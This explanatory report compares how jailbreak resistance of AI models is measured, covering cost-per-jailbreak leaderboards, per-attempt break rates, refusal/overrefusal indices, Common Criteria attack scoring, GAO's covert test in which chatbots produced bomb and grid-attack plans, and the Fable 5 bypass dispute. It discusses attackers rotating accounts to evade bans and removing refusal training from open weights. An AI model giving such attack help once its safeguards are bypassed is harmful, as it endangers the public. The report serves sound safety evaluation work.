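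The prices are rough estimates. FAR.AI got the $58 by dividing its spending on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But many of those jailbreaks share techniques, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which corrects for near-duplicates and assumes an attacker who screens combinations one at a time and stops at the first that passes a longer test. By that method, a universal jailbreak in a single area costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, outside biology, where FAR.AI found none for either model. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a Grok jailbreak in the cyber area at $24, while the second method gives $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

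The price covers only the fees for using the model. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out the risk of getting caught. Against Grok 4.5, a random search would need about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak, and screening each one in all five areas takes 40 requests, so the provider would see more than 600 harmful requests from somebody who had spent $58. An expert would be much less conspicuous. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one area, so the first one tried would probably work.

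### What it means that two models held

The $14,200 comes from the same reasoning as the upper bound for Claude Code's 0.00%. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could still be about 3 in 1,000, and an attacker would then need to try about 333 on average. The formula gives an average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay far less, although FAR.AI describes the figure as the least an attacker would have to spend. Because the figure reflects the size of the test, it is the same for every model and area where FAR.AI found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It therefore cannot show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

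All 1,500 combinations were static, and even the follow-up messages had fixed wording, whatever the model replied. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they need a separate search against each model, which costs too much to repeat across the whole test. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems. "Held" therefore means that the model withstood new combinations of known techniques from an attacker who did not learn from its replies. This rating is compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's June finding that its red-teamers needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single cyber requests.

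A ranking under static attack also doesn't reliably predict the ranking under adaptive attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks that continued over several turns, on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates on single messages, at 2.19% and 2.74%. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models did better against the longer attacks than against single messages.

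Mistakes by the grader could also produce a zero. FAR.AI used an AI model to grade the answers, and people checked 600 of its verdicts. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes on every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on all the biology goals would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because FAR.AI did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the biology zeros for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weaker evidence than they appear.

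This problem matters less for the two models whose safeguards held everywhere. The human reviewers found no successful attacks in a random sample of 200 attempts on two earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wired that nobody should read FAR.AI's results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since the count of 231 jailbreaks doesn't account for severity. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help an attacker more than other sources would.

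The same difficulty affects less formal tests. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. How dangerous these results were depends on whether the plans would have worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

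Shah's objection is strongest for chemistry and explosives, where the experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical goals disagreed most about how harmful the goals were. But it doesn't explain why attacks that failed on Fable 5 and Sol worked on Gemini. All four models were tested on the same goals, so grading each goal by severity would change how worrying Gemini's result is, but wouldn't bring it level with the other two.

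### Gray Swan's chance per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores models by the probability that their safeguards break within one attempt, instead of by a price. Two of the tracker's benchmarks test safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, using both single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks. The security company opened the tracker to the public at the start of December. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst.

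As with the Claude Code trials, k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the chemical scores.

| Model | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 10 independent attempts | Chemical, 50 independent attempts |
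|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

On a single attempt, Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely to break as GPT-6.2 Astra. After fifty attempts it is less than twice as likely, because Astra's chance of breaking rises proportionally more with repeated attempts. A single-attempt score of 1.4% therefore indicates good protection against somebody who tries once, but possibly poor protection against somebody who can keep trying for an afternoon.

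### Why real attempts are not independent

The 1.4% is an average over many attacks, and repeating the same attack tends to give the same result, as it probably did in the Claude Code test. In the extreme case, 1.4% of the attacks work every time and the rest never work. In that case, someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it fifty times has a 1.4% chance of succeeding, not about a 50% chance.

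In a test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, repeated attempts succeeded much less often than the formula predicts. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models. The weakest, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. It did so with 68.3%, about what two independent attempts would give. Evidently the model complied easily with some requests and never with others.

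Arena only repeated the same request. A person who changes the attack after each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Skill also matters. In a competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of those attempts broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, with a 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, so some people were probably much better than others.

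### How bans and monitoring limit the number of attempts

The provider of a hosted model can also reduce k by closing accounts. Suppose that each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability d. Every attempt then ends in a break, with probability p, or in a ban, with probability (1 − p)d, or in neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of a break before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

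With p at 1.4% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 12%. With p at 5.7%, as for Gemini 4 Neon, it is about 38%. At 1.4%, an attacker who could make fifty independent attempts without any risk of a ban would succeed about half the time, so monitoring can add a good deal of protection without changing the score on Gray Swan's benchmark. But if the attacker can open five accounts and the provider doesn't connect them, the 12% rises to about 48%, which removes most of that protection.

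The 10% is only an example. A real value would have to come from the providers, because only they can see how long abusive accounts survive. For a model that people run on their own computers, d is zero, and only the attacker's patience limits k.

### Artificial Analysis and the cost of refusing everything

A system that refused every request would be useless, but it would have a perfect score on both rankings, and FAR.AI would list its price as more than $14,200. *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis' launch article for its Safety Index, gives this as the reason for testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones of the same type. The index combines the share of harmful requests a system refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

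The index uses five tests. Four are adapted from public tests, and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreak techniques. *FORTRESS* (2025), one of the public tests, sets the same two requirements for an ideal safeguard, that it should stop hostile users and leave the model useful to everyone else. The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, so that disagreements about what a model should refuse have little effect on the score.

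The formula for a combined score determines how much it penalises excessive refusal. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds and answering harmless ones counts for one third. A system that refuses everything then scores 67 out of 100, while one that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 70% of the harmless ones scores 63. A harmonic mean is stricter because it gives zero to any system that scores zero on either part.

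The combined score also hides how often a system answers harmful requests. With the same two-thirds weight on refusals, a system that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 86. A system that does each 86% of the time gets the same score but answers fourteen times as many harmful requests. Anyone worried about misuse should check the refusal rate before using the combined score.

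FAR.AI's leaderboard has no such check on usefulness, and Fable 5's biology result comes partly from blocking biology questions in general. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed that block. Only a new test could show whether the narrower classifier holds up as well.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider's filters. It tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, so the provider's blocks count towards the score. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. An open-weight model's score therefore depends only on its training, and the same model might score better when a company offers it with added filters.

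In FAR.AI's benign test, the interface blocked every plain request sent to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything, so Fable 5's zero doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the interface blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost none in the other four areas. Those four areas are also where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, even though Sol's interface blocked only about 1% of the plain chemistry requests. This suggests that provider blocks aren't the only thing keeping attackers out. Either Sol's training was enough, or OpenAI's other filters stopped the answers later, while the model was writing.

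### Which question each number answers

| Ranking | Unit | Question it can help answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Dollars per universal jailbreak | Which model would a low-effort attacker find cheapest to break? | Adaptive attacks, and whether the system is still useful |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Chance of a break within one attempt | How likely is one attack to get through? | How many attempts the provider allows, and how alike they are |
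| Artificial Analysis' index | Weighted balance of refusals and answers | Which model refuses harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones? | The effort a determined attacker would need |

A business choosing a model would probably learn most from the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, since its work suffers whenever the model refuses a harmless request. A provider deciding how quickly to ban suspicious accounts needs the chance that each attempt succeeds, because that determines how much damage each extra attempt can do.

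The price of breaking a model's safeguards is most useful to governments, which have to consider all the available models together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. If Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 could give the same dangerous help, raising the price of breaking Fable 5's safeguards from $14,200 to $100,000 would protect nobody while breaking Grok 4.5's costs $58. If only Fable 5 could give that help, Grok's low price would not matter. To know which is the case, a government would also need to know what each model can do once its safeguards have failed, which none of the three rankings measures.

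## How Common Criteria and safe ratings state which attacker was resisted

Skilled people can eventually open almost any safe, so testing laboratories report which tools their testers used and how long the safe held. Under the Common Criteria, certification bodies for computer products use a points system to describe which attackers a product resisted. Both kinds of rating give a buyer more information than a simple pass.

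### Minutes and tools for a safe

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under its standard UL 687. To earn the TL-15 rating, a safe must resist common hand tools, picking tools, drills and similar equipment for fifteen minutes. The safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. For TL-30, the testers get thirty minutes and more tools, including power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Higher ratings add cutting torches and then explosives.

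The minutes in a rating count only the time testers spend working on the safe. The clock stops when they rest or change tools, so a fifteen-minute test can take much longer from start to finish. An owner can compare the rating with the time guards need to answer an alarm. A thirty-minute safe is good protection if guards arrive in ten minutes, but not if the building is empty and has no alarm.

Red-team hours are the nearest equivalent for an AI safeguard, but companies rarely publish a tool list with them.

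Some computer certification also gives evaluators a fixed amount of time. The European standard EN 17640 defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). Fixing the time makes products easier to compare, but it doesn't show what the same evaluators would have found with another week.

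### Points for an attack on a computer product

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Evaluators follow a companion manual, the Common Evaluation Methodology (ISO/IEC 18045). During vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN), they look for weaknesses, attack the product, and score each attack on five factors.

| Factor | Points |
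|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three 10; up to four 13; up to five 15; up to six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack cannot work |
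| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The sum is the attack potential, the strength an attacker needs for that attack. A product can hold one of five AVA_VAN levels, and a successful attack disqualifies it from every level that requires resistance to an attacker of that strength.

| Points the attack needs | Attack potential | AVA_VAN levels the product can still hold |
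|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The manual gives the example of a terminal that accepts a PIN of at least four digits, with no repeated digits or runs such as 4321. That leaves 5,026 possible four-digit PINs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment can do this within a week, so the attack scores one point and the lock would fail at every level.

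Suppose instead that evaluators find an attack that needs 16 points. A product certified at level 3 keeps its certificate, because that level requires resistance only to attackers up to Enhanced-Basic. The evaluators record the weakness as a residual vulnerability, meaning one that only a stronger attacker could exploit. The buyer learns that the weakness exists and roughly how strong an attacker would have to be to exploit it.

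FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, requires evaluators to list only the residual vulnerabilities in the next band up, because they will typically not recognise weaknesses that take a very strong attacker to exploit. An empty list is therefore not evidence that a very strong attacker would fail. The search is also narrower at the two lowest levels, where evaluators need to know only what security bulletins and mailing lists cover. From level 3 upwards, they also search conference papers and theses.

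According to the manual, its numbers have no mathematical proof behind them and may need adjusting for different technologies. Smartcard evaluators have adjusted them. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, then adds the two scores. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, issued its own version under the same title (2025). In a comparison of the scoring systems by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, more than four months of work scores 6 points if the attacker spends it finding the attack and 10 if every repetition takes that long.

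This separation would also suit universal jailbreaks, which are much easier to reuse than to find.

### An attacker who knows the design

The Common Criteria give a product some credit for keeping its design secret. If a proficient person needs critical knowledge of the design to complete an attack in a day, the attack scores 3 + 11 = 14 points, which is rated Moderate. If somebody posts that knowledge online, the score falls to 3 and the same product fails at every level.

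Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in 1883 that an army should not rely on secrecy of this kind. In *La cryptographie militaire*, he wrote that a cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can change a key more easily than it can replace a whole system. Security specialists still call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

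For an AI safeguard, the principle means testing against people who know which classifiers screen a conversation and what each is meant to block. Anthropic has published a good deal about the design of its classifiers, which fits the principle. But a classifier has no real equivalent of a key. An attacker can learn a lot about it by sending requests and seeing which ones it blocks. Retraining it takes more work than changing a key and may leave old weaknesses in place.

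Machine-learning researchers reached much the same rule by breaking one another's defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published ways of protecting image classifiers and similar models against inputs that an attacker has subtly altered. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. They had picked the defences as instructive examples, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general. It does show that designers can run an adaptive test that is too weak.

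*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported a 100% success rate, as judged by another AI model, against language models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), described in an earlier section, reported high success rates against 12 published defences. It also included a competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every defence they faced.

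The title of that paper summarizes the rule well. The defender has to finish the safeguard first, and the attacker then gets to study it. Designers who attack their own safeguards tend to target weaknesses they have already thought of, so a low score under someone else's adaptive attack is much better evidence than a low score under their own.

### The scope and date of a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a working computer system. The client and the testers agree beforehand which systems the testers may attack, by what methods and for how long. If the contract excludes deceptive emails to staff, a clean report is no evidence of whether the client would resist an attacker who sends them.

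Two tests by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, show how much a test's result can depend on where the attacker starts. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one organisation stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while another received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA then resumed the first test on the assumption that an intruder had already got in, and it eventually took full control of the main network domain at both organisations. If the first test had ended with the failed break-in, it would have missed that organisation's weak internal defences. A safeguards-off run similarly shows what happens after the outer defence fails.

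Testers can also choose too narrow a range of attackers. HSToday reported that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, once found that cybersecurity tests of American weapon systems did not reflect the full range of threats.

The date matters because people keep discovering new attacks. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says that evaluators should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if it is 30 or more days old by the final version of the report. An AI company that cites a red-team result from before a model's launch could likewise check that result against attacks researchers have published since.

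### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested whether the four most-used chatbot platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) would help plan an attack (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It did not tell the companies that make them. With advice from experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. The report labels the platforms A to D without identifying them.

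All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with common bypass techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO also consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. GAO validated only the parts it could safely check, so "viable" is partly an expert judgement.

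GAO tested each platform once, which proves that the safeguards could fail but gives only a rough idea of how often. If all four platforms had the same chance p of failing, which they may not, the probability of four failures in four tests would be p^4. That probability is below 5% when p is below about 0.47, so the chance of failure was probably at least 47% for testers like these. The test also cannot rank the platforms, because two faced one scenario and two faced the other.

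The plans contained no new information. GAO says the platforms helped by assembling existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. If so, this is real uplift, because a planner who needs months has more chances to give up or get caught. A direct measurement would compare GAO's testers with similar people who had the same assignment but only a search engine.

The companies replied that they have several layers of protection and have improved them since the test. FedScoop reports that Anthropic told GAO it plans for attackers to defeat any one safeguard, and that it objected to the comparison between models. The objection is fair because the platforms faced different scenarios, but it doesn't affect the finding that every platform produced a plan. The argument about layers is harder to assess because other layers might have led to a ban or a police report before a real attacker could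 act, but they did not prevent the investigators from getting the plans in this test.

One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency. It counted about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. But Kevin Walsh of GAO said that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the investigators got the useful answers they needed to make a plan even though the safeguards did well when counted by prompt.

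### Two attackers in points

The Common Criteria table can put GAO's investigators and Trajectory Labs on the same scale. Trajectory Labs' experts spent five days adapting an earlier attack, then used a safeguarded copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The scores below are illustrative, not an official rating. Trajectory Labs has two columns because several of its scores depend on facts Anthropic has not published.

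| Factor | GAO's investigators | Trajectory Labs, low estimate | Trajectory Labs, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0–3 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1–4 | 7 | 23 |
| Attack potential | Basic | Basic | High |

GAO's score is low on any reasonable reading because the work took less than a day per platform, used common bypass techniques, and required only ordinary access. An attack in the Basic band rules out all five levels. If certification had required these four chatbots not to help plan such attacks, all of them would have failed at the lowest level.

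The range for Trajectory Labs covers most of the scale. The low estimate counts only the five days of adaptation. But the manual defines elapsed time as the total time to discover a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out, so the work on the earlier version of the safeguards should count too. The high estimate assumes this earlier work brought the total to between two weeks and a month. It also assumes the team needed experts in both jailbreaking and browser security, had some information that Anthropic does not publish, and wrote substantial software.

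The window of opportunity is the hardest factor to score. Trajectory Labs had permission to attack, so the provider was not going to close its account, and this factor gets zero points in the low estimate. An outsider would have to keep access for five days while setting off the classifiers, which counts as moderate in the table, or 4 points. If the provider reliably shut out such users within a day, the right entry would be "none", because the attacker would not have time to finish.

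In a comparable example from the manual, regular patrols would catch an intruder who needs two weeks on the premises. The manual adds that this reasoning does not apply to a product people can reach over a network. An AI provider can still ban accounts, so the choice between 0, 4 and "none" depends on how long the provider takes to stop abusive users for good.

The low estimates for every factor except window of opportunity bring the total to 11 points, or Enhanced-Basic. That is probably the best single guess for an outsider who has Trajectory Labs' skills and already has a similar attack. A red-team report could narrow the range considerably by stating how long the earlier development took, what the testers knew and which tools they built.

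Each score applies to one kind of request, so the scores do not show that Opus 4.8's safeguards are generally better than the four chatbots'. The two teams wanted different things, and Anthropic had built the guarded copy's classifiers specifically to stop cyberattacks.

### An attacker who has the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. An attacker with the weights can leave out the provider's classifiers, and no provider can watch the conversations or close the attacker's account. The model's refusal training remains, but the attacker can remove that too.

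In a 2026 demonstration for members of Congress, researchers asked one model with built-in protections and one with its refusal mechanism deactivated to plan an attack on a public celebration, according to an account on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. The first refused and the second gave step-by-step help. This is the result one would expect, although the organisers concealed the models' names, so the two may also have differed in other ways.

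In the table's terms, this attacker has unlimited opportunity, because a person working on a private computer runs no risk of a ban. Knowledge of the target is public. The attacker may need some skill to remove the refusals, but often somebody else has already done this and shared the result. According to the manual, freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack. Even with 3 points for a proficient attacker and 4 for specialised computing equipment, the total is 7, which is still Basic.

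The chance of getting past the safeguards, p_A, is therefore close to one, so the attacker's success rate is close to c, the model's success rate with safeguards off. A score of zero for the safeguarded system gives almost no information about this attacker. The useful test is to turn the safeguards off and retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities, as a capable attacker might. Safeguards that limit what the model knows are a partial exception if retraining cannot restore the missing knowledge.

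If a developer keeps a model private, an attacker must first steal its weights. The difficulty of the theft then protects the model, and an evaluator could use the same table to rate the developer's computer security separately.

### Where the analogy fails

The Common Criteria suit products that behave the same way each time. The manual assumes that an evaluator who finds an attack can write down the steps and repeat them on another copy of the product. An AI model's answers vary by chance, so the same steps may work on only one attempt in 200. The points do not cover lucky accidents, although evaluators may cite such accidents to justify a different rating.

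An evaluator could convert an attack's chance of success into the average time it takes. At one minute per attempt, an attack that works once in 200 attempts takes a little over three hours on average and scores zero for elapsed time. But if the provider closes each account after 20 failures, the attacker will need about ten accounts. The manual scores physical products by how many samples the attacker needs. If each account counted as a sample, the window of opportunity would go from easy to moderate, and the rating would depend on the provider's monitoring as much as on the safeguard under test.

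A certificate also applies to a particular version of a product, but an AI company can change a model or its classifiers overnight without telling users. GAO tested the chatbots in spring, and by the time it released its report in November, all four companies said they had made improvements. GAO's results cannot confirm this. The software industry has a milder form of this problem. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often difficult or impossible to update, while companies regularly patch connected devices. Frequent updates let a company fix a jailbreak quickly, but an old test result may then underestimate or overestimate the current safeguards.

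GlobalPlatform also highlights attacks that spread from one device to many. A person who finds a universal jailbreak can send it to thousands of others, whereas a burglar who has opened one safe still has to carry the tools to the next. The points measure how hard an attack is, not how many people could use it afterwards.

The most serious difference is that nobody has a complete specification of what an AI model must refuse. A Common Criteria evaluation starts from a document that lists the product's security requirements, and an attack succeeds only if it defeats one of them. In a UL 687 test, anyone can check with a ruler whether the hole measures six square inches. But a nurse, a novelist and a murderer may ask an AI model about a poison in identical words. According to a GAO briefing on malicious use, generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions".

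Developers can write a narrower specification, as Anthropic did by listing forbidden questions for its classifier bounties. Such lists work less well for cyberattacks, where the same help can serve a defender or an intruder, as in the dispute over Trajectory Labs' reported breaks of Fable 5.1.

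## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and the question of how serious a bypass is

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it was serious. There was no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and Anthropic has since drafted one with several other companies.

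### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had called officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models through its cloud service. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss the report and said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks.

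According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company then received a call giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, instead wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In both accounts, Anthropic did not withdraw the model voluntarily.

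At about 5:30 that afternoon, the government sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

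Export controls were a poor way to deal with a jailbreak. They did not bar American citizens, who could have kept using the bypass if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from other users. They also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to trusted partners.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

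### Whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same thing. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also tested whether eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could.

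Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ordinarily ask and that AI models need to answer.

The administration was more concerned with the underlying model. One official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security in the same way because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is worrying even if the first output it produces is harmless, because later outputs could be worse.

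Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave little uplift, but it does not show what else the same technique could have obtained. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on tasks that Opus 4.8 usually fails and Mythos 5 usually completes, such as building a working Firefox exploit. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the only test it describes is the one on Amazon's findings.

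The comparison also depends on how the weaker models were tested, because a model given the right file and a hint that something is wrong with it has an easier task than one that has to search a large program. Anthropic does not describe how it prompted the weaker models or say whether their usual safeguards were on. If the safeguards were off, the models had the ability, but an ordinary user might still not have got the answer from them.

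### Inside and outside the safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had worked only on requests in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. They block these because some harmful requests look innocent and would get through if the classifiers blocked only clearly harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

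After redeploying the model, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
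| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin blocks some by mistake |

Suppose attackers send each of two systems 100 requests that it is supposed to block, and each system answers five. The first helps find flaws that older models can also find, while the second writes working exploits for flaws that only the strongest models can exploit. Both have an attack success rate of 5%, but only the second has given attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. A tester should therefore report successes by category as well as in total.

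A wide margin can also make a cautious company look worse than a careless one. The more harmless requests a company blocks, the more chances researchers have to get past a block, and each success can produce a headline about a jailbreak. A company that never blocked those requests would avoid those headlines.

But a success inside the margin is still a warning, because a technique that gets one request past a classifier that should have blocked it might also work on a more dangerous request. Only further testing can show which other requests it works on.

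Amazon's report also doesn't fit within the margin as neatly as Anthropic suggests. Finding the vulnerabilities belongs in the low-risk category if other models could do it. The code demonstrating an exploit is harder to place, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The better argument for calling the demonstration harmless is that Haiku 4.5 could write it too.

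### The new classifier

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but that rate does not measure how well it would work against an attacker who changed the technique. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

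The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. In July, Mercor measured a ten-point drop in Fable 5's software engineering score, which gives a rough idea of the effect if this classifier caused the drop.

It is unclear how much security Anthropic gained in return. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user gets a similar answer. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix took almost nothing away from them. The fix would be more useful if the technique could also have led to more dangerous answers, which is what worried the government.

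The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong, including the earlier one, which had prompted the export controls.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a jailbreak that is merely informational up to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator assigns a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

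| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts in hacking | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
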